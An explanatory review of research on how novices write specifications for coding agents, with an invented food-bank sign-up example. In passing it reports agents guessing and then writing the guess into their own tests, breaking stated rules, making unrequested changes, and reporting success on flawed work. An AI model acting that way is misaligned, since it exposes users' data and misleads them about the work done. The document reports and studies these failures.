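# How novices write task specifications for coding agents, and where those specifications fail

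## What a coding agent has to be told

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and continues for many steps after a single instruction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Both accept instructions in ordinary language, so a novice with little or no programming experience can ask for a working website and often get one. The specification is everything the novice tells the agent about what they want, in the first request and in later messages. Professional programmers working from a specification can usually ask its author what a sentence meant, but an agent may start building before anyone has noticed what the specification leaves out.

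### From one request to many actions

A coding agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in OpenAI's product. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the person's message with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the current folder, and sends it all to the model. The model returns either a message for the person or a tool call, which is a request to run a command or change a file. The harness carries out each tool call, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model, until the model returns a message instead. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same cycle as three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result.

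In an invented example of this loop, a food bank volunteer who has never programmed opens the organisation's small website project in a coding agent and types, "Make a page where volunteers can sign up for shifts." The agent reads the project and finds a table of current volunteers with their names, email addresses and phone numbers. It plans a page that lists each shift and the people on it. It then edits the files, adds a column to the volunteer table, starts the site, checks that the form saves an entry, and reports that the page is ready. While planning, the agent had to decide whether to show phone numbers beside the names, because the volunteer hadn't mentioned them.

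Code completion, an older form of AI assistance, limits the damage from a gap like this. A completion tool suggests the next few lines in the file a programmer has open, and the programmer accepts or rejects them before going on, so a wrong guess wastes only one suggestion. The agent, however, writes its guess about phone numbers into the page and then into the test that checks the page, so the test passes even if the guess is wrong. The agent could use its closing message to ask a question, but agents often guess instead, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) set out to measure this tendency.

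A coding agent can make a mistake many steps before any sign of it appears. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,184 failed agent runs step by step. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, while the first visible sign typically came around step 16. In one run, the command to enter the project's folder failed silently at step 2. The agent took the silence to mean success and built a whole website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the agent could not store the work in version control. The most common cause of failure, at 30.7%, was an unchecked assumption about the task or the computer. The models dated from around 2025 and passed fewer than half of their tasks, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

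Newer models still tend to build on mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 20 requests where each request starts from the code left by the previous one. The agents completed 66 to 84% of the individual requests but, on average, only 51% of the chains. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code. Some of that gap exists because hard requests cluster together, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the original developers' code. Every request in this benchmark came with a full specification, so the result shows the effect of building on an error without the added effect of an incomplete request. A wrong guess about something the user left unstated should be even harder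 to catch, because no test that the agent derives from the request alone can expose it.

Mistakes in instructions can accumulate in the same way. When an agent splits a long job into dependent parts, an ambiguity or missed constraint at the start carries through the later parts, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the user's side as a "clarification spiral", in which the agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and adds instructions, and new misunderstandings appear.

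### Goal, constraint and acceptance criterion

A request is underspecified when it fits several results, only some of which the person would accept. A specification can be divided into three parts. The goal is what the software should do. A constraint is something the agent must leave unchanged, avoid or respect. An acceptance criterion is a checkable condition for calling the work done. The volunteer's sentence contains only a goal.

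| | The request states | An agent can safely infer | Only the volunteer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Volunteers sign up for shifts on a page | The form needs a name and a choice of shift | A full shift offers a waiting list |
| Constraint | Nothing | The rest of the site should keep working | Only the shift coordinator may see phone numbers; the existing volunteer records must not change |
| Acceptance criterion | Nothing | The page loads and saves an entry | The ninth person to choose an eight-place shift lands on the waiting list; a visitor who has not logged in finds no phone numbers |

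An agent can infer the entries in the middle column from convention or from the project's files. It can't infer those in the right column from either, so even a better model would have to ask or guess.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides instructions into goals, constraints and context (the inputs, data sources and surroundings needed for the job). It treats completion requirements as part of the goal, but keeping acceptance criteria separate is useful for novices, because a person can describe a page well and still give no way to check it. The paper also distinguishes ambiguous information from missing information. "Keep phone numbers private" would be ambiguous, since it could mean private from the public or private from other volunteers. The volunteer's request has no sentence about keeping phone numbers private, so that information is missing.

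Missing constraints are especially easy to overlook because an agent can finish the task without them. When Huang and colleagues withheld the constraints from their tasks, agents completed 77.5% of runs, about the same as with full instructions, but followed the withheld rules in only 4.7%. The researchers had equipped the test environments with tools that could break those rules, so compliance would probably fall less in an ordinary project. Still, a volunteer who leaves out a constraint receives a finished page and a report of success. Some breaches are also hard to reverse. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots cannot undo changes to remote systems such as databases. If the volunteer records are in a live database, the constraint on them matters more than any instruction about the page's appearance.

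Acceptance criteria matter because Claude Code stops when the work looks done, according to Anthropic's *Best practices*. The guide says the person has to catch every mistake unless Claude Code has a check it can run, such as tests, a build or screenshots to compare. Few novices can write a test, but the criteria in the table don't require one. The volunteer can open the page without logging in and look for a phone number. Even a crude report of what she finds can help. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a bare message that verification had failed, followed by one attempt at repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The models judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time.

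### Missing, misread or not followed

The phone numbers could end up on the public page for three reasons, and the page would look the same in each case. The volunteer may never have mentioned them. She may have written that "only the team" should see them, meaning the two coordinators, and the agent misread "the team" as everyone who signs up. Or she may have written that nobody except the shift coordinator may see them, and the agent published them anyway.

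The person has to supply any missing information, whether or not the agent asks for it. If the agent misreads the specification, the person needs to reword it or add an example. If the agent breaks a clear rule, rewriting the rule may not help, and the person needs a check on the result or a technical limit on what the agent can do.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found all three in the 20,574 recorded real-world sessions they studied in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to the agent's work, and each episode could have more than one cause. An underspecified instruction was a cause in 15% of episodes. The agent misread the developer's intention in 27%, and 44% of those misreadings began with a gap in the prompt. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built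 an endlessly scrolling page. The most common identified cause, at 36%, was the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received.

Those shares do not transfer directly to novices. The users were developers, and a language model assigned the labels, matching expert judgment on causes in 72% of a checked sample. The method also finds a problem only when the user objects. If a volunteer never discovers that the phone numbers are public, she doesn't complain, and her session log looks like a success. Missing constraints therefore probably account for more than 15% of a novice's trouble.

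Coding agents can break clear rules regardless of the user's experience. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents obey stated rules, agents broke 23.8% of the rules that required an action and 20.8% of those that forbade or limited one. Long sessions may be part of the reason. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic acknowledges that this can lose detailed early instructions. An hour after the volunteer clearly states her rule about phone numbers, it could be missing from the text the model receives.

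Agents also make changes that nobody requested, such as redesigning the home page while adding the sign-up form. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, classifies this overreach separately from failure to follow instructions. The two can overlap when the person has explicitly ruled the change out.

### The abstraction gap

Users who know what they want may still not know how to ask for it. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, studied this problem in people using Codex, then the name of a code-generating model rather than an agent, to analyse spreadsheet data. A user can phrase the same request in countless ways, but only some match the level of detail at which the system can act reliably, and the user cannot see what that level is. Liu and colleagues call the distance between the user's request and that level the "abstraction gap", and the search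 for suitable wording "abstraction matching".

Choosing words that a system will reliably act on is a separate step from forming an intention and finding a function that serves it. A cook with a voice assistant who wants to avoid overcooking an egg must first realise that a two-minute timer would help, and only then work out which words will reliably set one. Language models have made this last step easier to attempt, because they turn nearly any phrase into some action, whereas older systems often rejected phrases they could not interpret. But the step has also become harder to learn, because users can tell little from an odd result about what to write next time. Liu and colleagues built and tested a tool that translates the generated code back into an editable request.

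Coding agents can break a large task into steps by themselves, but they still need some details from the user. Anthropic tells users that they don't need to name the files to read or the commands to run. It also advises them to refer to specific files, mention constraints and point to examples. A programmer can tell which details to supply, but a novice has little basis for choosing. "Keep the phone numbers safe" is too general, because an agent could encrypt the stored numbers and still print them on the page. "Restrict read access on the phone column to the coordinator role" is precise, but requires concepts the volunteer has never met. "Nobody except the shift coordinator should be able to see phone numbers" is precise enough to act on and uses only words she knows. For many constraints, the right level of detail is probably a statement of who can see or do what, though she still has to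 realise that she needs to specify this.

### Vibe coding and the meanings of "novice"

Vibe coding means building software by prompting an AI and judging the result by running it, without reading the code. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in a post on 2 February 2025, describing a way of working where programmers can "forget that the code even exists".

Some vibe coders are experienced programmers. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed more than eight hours of video of people who called their own work vibe coding, and all of them had programming expertise. These programmers scanned code quickly, edited some of it by hand and decided when to stop relying on the AI. A programmer can work on the code directly when vibe coding fails, but the food-bank volunteer has no other way to work. She also can't conclude that phone numbers are private because she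 doesn't see them on a web page, since the page can hide them from view and still send them to every visitor's browser.

Researchers use the word "novice" in at least three ways. Some mean people with little or no programming experience, like the spreadsheet users Liu and colleagues had in mind, who never saw the generated code. In studies of programming education, it often refers to students who have taken one course. They cannot build a web application unaided, but they know what a function is and have practised describing inputs and outputs. Other researchers use it for anyone unfamiliar with the task at hand, which can include an engineer with twenty years' experience who has never handled a food bank's records.

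Each group is likely to leave out different things. The volunteer knows who may see the phone numbers but doesn't know the terms for describing access rules. The engineer knows those terms, but may not know that the numbers are sensitive or that the existing records must not change. A student solving a set exercise knows some of the terms, and the researcher usually supplies the facts. Results from students are therefore better evidence of how people phrase a known requirement than of whether they would have thought of it themselves.

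## Experiments with small programs and a known right answer

A controlled experiment can show how well people phrase a requirement, because the researchers decide in advance what the program must do. The participant only has to describe that behaviour well enough for another person, or a model, to implement it. When the result is wrong, the researchers can compare the description with the known answer and see what it lacks. Most such experiments ask for a single function, a short piece of code that takes inputs and produces an output, and the participants are usually university students.

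### Instructions for another person

Decades before computers could act on plain-language instructions, researchers studied how non-programmers describe procedures. Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, asked 14 college students unfamiliar with computers to imagine working as file clerks in a personnel office that kept three files on its employees. Management made six requests, such as a list of everyone over 50 who earned more than eight dollars an hour. For each request, the students typed step-by-step instructions that someone else, such as a new clerk, could follow.

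The students said the requests were straightforward and needed little explanation. They started typing almost immediately and hardly edited what they wrote. Miller counted the actions missing from their instructions. On each of the two easiest requests, the students left out only one action in total. On the hardest they left out 54, or nearly four per student. That request drew on all three files and had two alternative conditions: technicians earning at least six dollars an hour, or unmarried employees earning less than six. One file listed people by employee number instead of name, so the clerk first had to look up each number elsewhere. This was among the steps the students omitted most often. They also left out steps that probably seemed too obvious to mention. When management wanted to know each employee's wages, some students never told the clerk to multiply the hours by the hourly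 rate.

Miller could not tell whether the students had worked out a full procedure and written down only part of it, or had never worked one out. An earlier experiment somewhat supports the second explanation. Miller (1974) had non-programmers build name-sorting programs from simple English commands, and they did worse when a condition involved "or" or a negation.

Many gaps were harmless because a human reader could fill them. No student wrote out what to do when a condition was false. A typical pair of steps told the clerk to see whether a person was over 50 and to write the name on a list. Miller tried these two steps on about two dozen people without programming training, and nearly all of them said that of course you go on to the next person if this one is too young. They knew this from experience. In 42% of cases, readers also needed information from outside the current step to work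 out what the student was referring to.

Miller also noticed that people tend to name the main action first and add restrictions afterwards. For example, a set of packing instructions might begin with large red decorations, twelve to a box, with the restriction to leave out broken ones only in the last line. This order does no harm if the packer reads all the instructions before starting. But if a novice thinks of a restriction only after sending the request, the agent may already have done the work without it.

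*Studying the Language and Structure in Non-Programmers' Solutions to Programming Problems* (Pane, Ratanamahatana and Myers, 2001) compared the vocabulary and structure of non-programmers' solutions with those of modern programming languages. Its premise was that programming may be harder than necessary because it forces beginners to express solutions in unfamiliar ways. Language models have removed much of that burden, since nobody now has to learn a formal notation to get a working program, but people's instructions still have omissions. A model can usually fill in "go on to the next person", as Miller's readers did, because only one continuation makes sense. When a shift is full on the food bank volunteer's page, however, there are at least two sensible continuations, such as turning people away or offering them a waiting list.

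### Describing a function from examples

By 2023, researchers could run this kind of experiment with a language model in place of the clerk. For *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) recruited 120 students at three selective US institutions. All had completed an introductory programming course but no later one. Each student worked through eight problems from a pool of 48. The researchers had adapted these problems from the courses' materials, so the students had already passed a course that required them to write similar programs by hand.

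A web page showed students a function's name, the names of its inputs, and a few sample inputs with the correct outputs. For example, given the list 2, 2, 2 and the number 3, a function named exp produced the list 8, 8, 8. The student had to work out that the function raises every number in the list to the given power, then describe this in English. The site sent Codex, the older code-generating model, the description and the names of the function and its inputs, but not the examples. The site then ran the resulting code on the examples and showed the student the code and any failures. Students could revise the description and try again, or move on, but they could not edit the code. Half of the problems had a five-minute limit.

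Nguyen and colleagues presented each problem through examples because students could have copied a written description. In an earlier study of 10- to 17-year-olds, which they cite, 32% of the prompts were word-for-word copies of an expert's text. A written description might also have given students technical terms that they would not have recalled on their own. But the students had to work out the rule from the examples before they could describe it, and about 10% reported trouble understanding a problem. A few examples can also fit more than one rule, so the researchers checked that each set exercised every line of a correct solution and caught deliberately introduced errors. They also confirmed that, for every problem, at least one English description led Codex to working code and the names alone did not.

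The students eventually solved 57% of their problems, but only 24% of their individual attempts succeeded. The second figure is lower because it counts every failed attempt, including those on problems the student later solved. Lack of effort was not the main obstacle. One student succeeded on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26. Success rates varied widely by kind of problem, from 33% for sorting to 74% for operations on text. Students did no better on a problem when it came last in the session than when it came first, so an hour of practice with immediate test results produced little measurable improvement.

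Some of the difficulty came from the model. Codex solved only 46% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark of short Python functions, and its behaviour was hard to learn from. In 107 cases a student submitted the same prompt more than once, and in 86 of them Codex wrote a substantially different function. One student wondered, "if I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" In 70 of the 340 problems that students abandoned, they had edited the prompt but received the same wrong code again. A novice trying to work out which edits help would learn nothing useful from either experience.

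The most common response to a failed prompt was to add detail, which 48 of the 120 students mentioned. On problems that took more than one attempt, successful students added about nine words on average between their first and last prompts. The word count does not show whether those words gave the model new information.

### Missing information or the wrong words

Many students suspected that a prompt's success depended on its vocabulary. Of the 120, 46 imagined that the model looked up keywords, and 21 said they added more programming terms after a prompt failed. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation against another, that students leave out information the model needs. It used StudentEval, a public collection of 1,749 prompts by 80 students. The collection comes from the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence of how often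 beginners struggle.

To test the effect of vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues took 953 of the prompts and marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as lists, loops and strings (pieces of text). They then replaced one term at a time with alternatives that students commonly use. For instance, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers". Two versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, generated code from the prompts before and after each of 65 such replacements.

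Most replacements made little difference, and putting the standard term into a weak prompt did not reliably improve it. Some loose terms did reduce success, mainly when the new word already meant something else to a programmer. In Python, for example, a "set" is a different structure from a list, and printing a result shows it on the screen, while returning it passes it back to the rest of the program. Novices have no easy way of knowing which everyday words have a second, technical meaning.

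These replacements tested single terms, and other features of style may matter more. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) cites a 2025 study, *NLPerturbator*, in which grammatical errors significantly reduced models' performance on coding tasks. Changes of structure, such as phrasing a statement as a question, also significantly reduced it.

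Lucchetti and colleagues tested the second explanation by measuring the information in students' prompts. Experienced programming teachers listed the clues for each problem, where a clue is one piece of information about what the function should do. For 303 sequences of attempts, they marked the clues in the student's first prompt and recorded whether each revision added a clue, removed one, changed its level of detail or changed nothing of substance.

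One problem, total_bill, is to calculate the cost of a shopping trip from a list of groceries and a tax rate. The first example has six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50, with 7% tax. The goods come to 14.43, and the tax raises this to 15.4401, but the expected output is 15.44, so the function has to round to two decimal places. The exact totals in the other two examples are 14.43 and 10.5, so only the first example shows that rounding is needed.

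One student's first prompt described the whole calculation correctly: multiply the second and third items in each entry, add up the results, and multiply by the tax rate plus one. The code failed because the prompt did not mention rounding. After seeing the failed test, the student added a sentence asking the model to "shorten it to two decimal places". The next attempt passed, even though "shorten" isn't the standard term for rounding.

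A second student never solved the problem. The student's first prompt also lacked the clue about rounding, though it contained most of the clues. The second prompt made a trivial change. The third gave more detail about the structure of the list, which the student had already described well enough, and the code returned to an earlier failure. The fourth added a missing clue, but not the one about rounding. The student then gave up, although many others who reached the same point succeeded by adding the rounding clue.

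Lucchetti and colleagues drew such histories as graphs, grouping prompts by the test results of the code they produced. Prompts with quite different wording belong to the same group if their code gives the same outputs. Lines between the groups trace each student's revisions. For total_bill, the students' prompts led to ten different results, one of them correct. When a student's revised prompt leads back to an earlier result, the student has entered a cycle.

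Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The paper's introduction describes prompts with missing clues as almost always failing, which overstates the difference. Some incomplete prompts succeeded because an informative function name supplied the missing fact. Others succeeded because the student wrote the expected outputs into the prompt, so the code passed the tests without solving the general problem. The 40% is therefore an upper limit on how often an incomplete prompt led to a properly working function.

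Students who entered a cycle went on to solve the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who did not, and the rate fell to 14% for cycles of more than three steps. A clue was usually missing, yet three-quarters of the edits inside cycles neither added nor removed one. Just over half of these edits were trivial rewrites, and the rest changed the detail of an existing clue. Extra detail sometimes helped, since a clue can be present but too vague for the model to act on. Of the 44 sequences that broke out of a cycle, 20 did so by adding detail to an existing clue, 13 by adding a new clue and only 7 through a trivial edit.

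The evidence on vocabulary is stronger than the evidence on clues. Lucchetti and colleagues changed words while holding everything else constant, so they could measure the effect of each word. For clues, they only observed which ones students included, and a prompt that lacks a clue may have other faults. The teachers also drew up their lists of clues partly from prompts that succeeded, so some of the link between clues and success comes from how the lists were made. Huang and colleagues' experiment avoids both problems and also suggests that missing information leads to failure. In it, agents rarely obeyed constraints that the researchers had withheld.

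Some prompts included all the necessary information but still failed because they were ambiguous. In a problem about adding up the masses of planets, one student wrote "If the key is a planet", where a key is the label of an entry in a table. The input was also named planets, and the model wrote a check for whether the key appeared in that input. Every key did, so the check excluded nothing. A more technical word for "planet" would not have helped.

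### People who had never programmed

Feldman and Anderson (2024), in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, repeated Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with 67 undergraduates who had no programming experience beyond an occasional school activity. They used the same site and model but wrote a longer tutorial and gave each person four of the easier kinds of problem. They compared the results with how Nguyen and colleagues' students did on their first four problems.

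| | One programming course | No programming experience |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of four | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Attempts per problem | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| How often a prompt worked when rerun | 26% | 9% |
| The same, for prompts that had succeeded | 62% | 42% |

The non-programmers made more attempts but solved about half as many problems. One of them submitted 90 prompts and solved two of the four problems. Even their successful prompts worked less than half the time when Feldman and Anderson reran them on another model, so some of the successes were luck. Students choose whether to take a programming course, and those who do may already differ in interest or confidence, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the course alone.

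Feldman and Anderson examined two problems in detail. The first, andCount, asks for the number of "&" symbols in a list of four short strings. Ten of the eleven non-programmers who tried it succeeded on the first attempt, mostly by asking the model to count the "&" symbols. Their prompts worked 94% of the time when rerun, compared with 58% for the students who had taken a course. Those students often tried to specify how the data was structured and made mistakes doing so. A little technical knowledge can apparently make a prompt worse when a plain description is enough.

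The second problem, readingIceCream, asks for the sum of the numbers at the ends of several lines of text. The same 11 people wrote 63 prompts for it, and none worked. Yet Feldman and Anderson judged 29 of those prompts adequate, including "add values at the end of each line and output the sum." At least for this problem, a large part of the failure was due to the model, but participants often didn't see it that way. Non-programmers were more likely to blame themselves than students who had taken a programming course, and some concluded that they weren't suited to technical work.

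They also blamed their vocabulary, and 42% mentioned problems with wording. Feldman and Anderson recommend teaching programming terms, and Lucchetti and colleagues list *NoviCode*, a 2024 study of programs generated from novices' descriptions, among several papers that treat technical language as a barrier. The replacement experiment casts doubt on whether it is one, but leaves the question open for complete beginners. Some of the replacement words came from reading the non-programmers' prompts, but Lucchetti and colleagues tested them in prompts written by students who had taken a course.

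Course students did much better in a study with simpler problems and a newer model. In *Integrating Natural Language Prompting Tasks in Introductory Programming Courses*, Kerslake, Prather and colleagues (2024) gave engineering students pictures of a task, such as finding the last zero in a list, and had GPT-3.5 write code from their descriptions. About half of the first prompts worked, and nearly all of the 726 students solved every problem in the end. That final figure overstates their success because the researchers had excluded anyone who did not complete the required lab sessions, so the first attempts are more informative. Students who strongly agreed that programming was difficult succeeded on 46% of first attempts, compared with 56% for those who disagreed. The gap was much wider on their first programming exam, where the same groups averaged 43% and 72%. Describing a small task seems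 to depend less on programming ability than writing the code does, at least among students already halfway through a course.

### Human readers and models

Miller's students wrote for a person and the later students wrote for a model, and a sentence that works for one may fail for the other. In another exercise, Kerslake and colleagues showed students code that reverses a string and asked them to describe it so that the model could recreate it. "Reverses a string" worked, but "takes a string and turns it backwards" did not, although a person would probably have understood it.

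In a 2025 experiment by Pickering and colleagues, people with and without programming experience described input-output problems both to a language model and to another person. According to Thorgeirsson and colleagues, programmers had a modest advantage, but communication style mattered more than expertise. Generous use of examples was one of the features that mattered.

This finding shows that the earlier experiments were artificial in one respect. The model was given none of the three examples that the student describing total_bill could see. A student using a current agent could paste all three into the request, and the agent could then run its code, find that it returns 15.4401 instead of 15.44, and correct the rounding itself. Examples would not be enough for every request, because they too can fit more than one rule, but a novice can often write down a correct result without knowing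 how to describe the calculation behind it.

### Newer models and larger tasks

The success rates are a poor guide to what the same prompts would achieve now, because all of these models are old. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of Codex that OpenAI first released in 2021, and even Llama 3.1, on which Lucchetti and colleagues still found the student prompts challenging, dates from 2024. A stronger model should help most where a person had already written an adequate description, as in readingIceCream. It should also be better at supplying conventional details. A shop's bill normally ends in whole cents, so a current model might round total_bill without any instruction. But that guess would be wrong if another part of the shop's software needed the exact figure.

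The findings about people should hold for longer than the success rates. Miller's participants and the 2023 students both left out facts that they knew or had in front of them, and the students often responded to a failure by rephrasing what they had already written. Neither habit depends on a particular model, though the harm they do depends on whether the model can recover the missing fact from elsewhere.

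In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, each attempt started afresh, so a student could not build on earlier exchanges, and the model could not ask questions. An agent can use the earlier conversation and the project's files, and it can ask the user what to do about a full shift. But it can also do damage that a single function cannot. The total_bill function has no existing customer records to protect and no earlier features to preserve, so we can learn almost nothing about constraints from experiments of this size.

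Participants in these experiments also don't have to think of the requirement themselves. In her own project, the food bank volunteer has to imagine a ninth person choosing a shift with only eight places before she can describe a waiting list.

The students also did not have to judge the result. Three-quarters of the attempts in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment failed, and the site immediately told the student about each failure. The researchers automated this check because students often miss errors on their own. In an earlier classroom study that they cite, 19 beginners built a game with GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, and many accepted incorrect code without noticing.

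## A test of which people specify applications well

A small application is harder to describe than a single function, and its user usually has to judge alone whether it works. Thorgeirsson and colleagues at ETH Zurich studied which skills go with doing this well. They asked 100 students to direct a coding agent without seeing any code, and tested them on writing, computer science and general reasoning. They preregistered the study, recording their questions and planned analyses before collecting data. Students who knew more computer science built better applications, and so did better writers, though the link with writing was weaker.

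### Three applications to copy or extend

Eight people with expertise in vibe coding, including professors, a schoolteacher and a front-end developer, each proposed a task and then rated the others' proposals anonymously. Tasks had to be realistic, need no advanced mathematics and take 10 to 15 minutes with an agent. The researchers used the top-rated ideas for two of their three tasks. Students had to rebuild a meal planner and add features to an app for organising university courses.

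The researchers designed the third task themselves. The German technology site heise's news report on the study, *What makes good vibe coders?*, describes the task as rebuilding an abstract app with no discernible purpose. The app's buttons and fields behaved in obvious ways, but their labels gave no hint of what it was for. An agent asked for a "meal planner" can fill gaps in the request by drawing on the many meal planners in its training data. Thorgeirsson and colleagues called the third task "decontextualized" because students had no such label to give the agent.

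Students received a working sample application for each task instead of a written specification that they could copy. In a pilot with ten students, some overlooked relevant features of the sample. The researchers therefore added a banner that showed how many features a student had yet to try. In all but 3 of the 300 submissions in the main study, the student had tried every feature.

The platform resembled commercial tools such as Replit and Lovable, with a chat on the left and the running application on the right. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. Students could send as many follow-up messages as time allowed and return to an earlier version if a change went wrong. The platform showed the agent's output as it worked but blurred it so nobody could read or copy the code.

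One of the researchers then graded every application without knowing who had made it, scoring each core feature on a four-point scale from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations" and ignoring colours and dimensions. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was about 0.45, and no student averaged more than 0.83 across the three tasks. The scores partly reflect speed, because some students ran out of time when they were close to a correct solution. No second person graded the applications, so the consistency of the scores is unchecked.

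### The students and their other tests

To measure writing skill, the researchers gave students 20 minutes to explain a technical concept from their studies to an educated reader outside the field. Two people graded each essay for its structure, clarity and language, and a third stepped in when their marks differed by more than ten points out of a hundred. The graders' agreement was 0.73, slightly below the researchers' target of 0.75.

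The computer science test had 12 questions in pseudocode, which resembles code but isn't written in any particular programming language. Students had to recognise concepts, work out what a piece of code does and complete unfinished code. The general reasoning test had 16 puzzles involving words, letter sequences, visual patterns and rotated shapes.

These students had more preparation than the food bank volunteer. All had completed an introductory computer science course, used a language model for programming and reached an advanced level of English. About half were studying engineering or technology. Even so, their scores on the computer science test ranged from one correct answer to all twelve, with an average of just over six.

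### Computer science and writing as predictors

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relationship. Computer science scores correlated 0.39 with performance on the applications, and essay grades correlated 0.29. General reasoning correlated 0.35 and might explain the other two correlations, since people who reason well may also write well and learn programming easily. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each skill correlated with performance among students with equal reasoning scores.

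| | Correlation with performance | With reasoning held constant | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.059 |

The link with computer science remained statistically significant, but the link with writing did not. This is only weak evidence that writing is irrelevant, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect correlations of about 0.30, and their estimate for writing is compatible with anything from just below zero to 0.39. The reasoning test was also short and fairly imprecise, so controlling for its score may not have removed the whole effect of reasoning from either estimate.

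The computer science and writing measures together accounted for 0.208 of the variance in performance, or about 21%. Writing alone accounted for 0.083, so the unique variance for computer science, meaning the share that writing could not account for, was 0.125. The unique variance for writing was 0.059.

Computer science contributed about twice as much as writing in this sample, but the uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap widely, and another hundred students could narrow the gap or reverse it. The calculation also left out reasoning. Almost four-fifths of the variation in performance was unrelated to either score, so neither test would be much use for predicting how well a particular person will do.

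Students' computer science knowledge and writing skill were only weakly correlated (0.13). Both also predicted success on the most computational part of the meal planner, with correlations of 0.32 for computer science and 0.20 for writing. This part had to add up the costs and nutrients of a weekend's meals and compare them with set limits.

### Better writers and better prompts

Good writers might have done better because they wrote better prompts. To explore this, Thorgeirsson and colleagues asked a member of the expert panel to grade each student's prompts for coherence, clear instructions and complexity suited to the task. The grader saw neither the essays nor the applications. Prompt quality correlated 0.35 with essay grades and 0.48 with performance, so it predicted performance better than any of the three tests.

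The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between writing and performance passes through prompt quality. They put all the scores on a common scale. A one-point advantage in writing went with a 0.35-point advantage in prompt quality. Among students with equal essay grades, a one-point advantage in prompt quality went with a 0.43-point advantage in performance. Multiplying these two numbers gives the part of the link that passes through prompt quality, 0.15, which is about half of the total of 0.29. The remaining 0.14 was no longer statistically significant.

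The calculation assumes that better prompts led to better applications, but how well the applications worked may also have affected the prompt grades. The grader marked the whole series of messages for each task, including any attempts at repair. A student whose first request worked was less likely to send a string of confused corrections, so early success could have raised the grade for prompt quality.

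The grades also do not distinguish clarity from completeness, because the grading did not track which features each prompt mentioned. A student might describe four features clearly and forget the fifth. Lucchetti and colleagues recorded such omissions in prompts for single functions. A similar count for these applications could show whether good writers leave out less or express the same content better.

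### A prediction that failed

Thorgeirsson and colleagues predicted that writing would matter most for the decontextualized task, because the agent could not guess what an app with meaningless labels was supposed to do. The correlation between writing and performance was 0.24 on that task, 0.25 when students added features to the course app, and 0.15 when they rebuilt the meal planner. Because the predicted pattern did not appear, the researchers did not run the more elaborate statistical comparison they had planned.

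Familiar labels may have helped less than expected. An agent can produce a plausible meal planner from the words "meal planner", but the grader was looking for the features of a particular one. The food bank volunteer has the same difficulty, because her sign-up page is of a common kind but has an unusual rule about who may see phone numbers. However, the differences between the three correlations are small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't settle whether the original idea is right.

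### Students who used AI more often

The researchers also checked whether students who knew more computer science did better because they had more practice with language models. Students who reported using the models more often tended to build worse applications (a correlation of −0.26) and write worse essays (−0.28), but their computer science scores were no different from other students'.

Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that relying on language models may weaken people's ability to express themselves, or that weaker writers may use the models more, and both could be true. Their published correlations imply that the correlation between AI use and performance shrinks to about −0.19 among students with equal essay grades, so writing skill may explain some of the link but probably not all of it.

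The students reported how often they used language models in general, which could mean translating emails or summarising lecture notes. Someone who has spent months building applications with an agent may have learned things that this question does not measure. Still, the result makes it unlikely that familiarity with AI explains why students who knew more computer science did better.

### Why computer science might help

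Nobody could see the code, so reading it cannot explain that advantage either. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science courses may teach a structured way of thinking that carries over to specifications. Students learn to break a problem into parts and to consider each case a program may encounter. Someone with this habit might ask what happens when a shift on the volunteer's sign-up page is full, or when two people choose the last place at the same time. Miller's students, who had no such training, often left out steps when a task had several conditions.

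This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The mediation analysis covered only writing, so it does not estimate how much of the computer science advantage came from better prompts. Students with more training might also have been better at diagnosing faults. For example, if a total on the meal planner fails to update after a meal is removed, a student who understands how programs store values may guess the cause and describe it to the agent.

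The researchers also suggest that computer science gives students a better vocabulary for prompts. Some of their results seem to fit, since students who used a wider range of words in their prompts built better applications. But a student who describes more features will usually need more kinds of words, so the range may reflect how much the student specified. Lucchetti and colleagues' word-substitution experiment also counts against this explanation, because putting standard programming terms into weak prompts did not reliably improve them.

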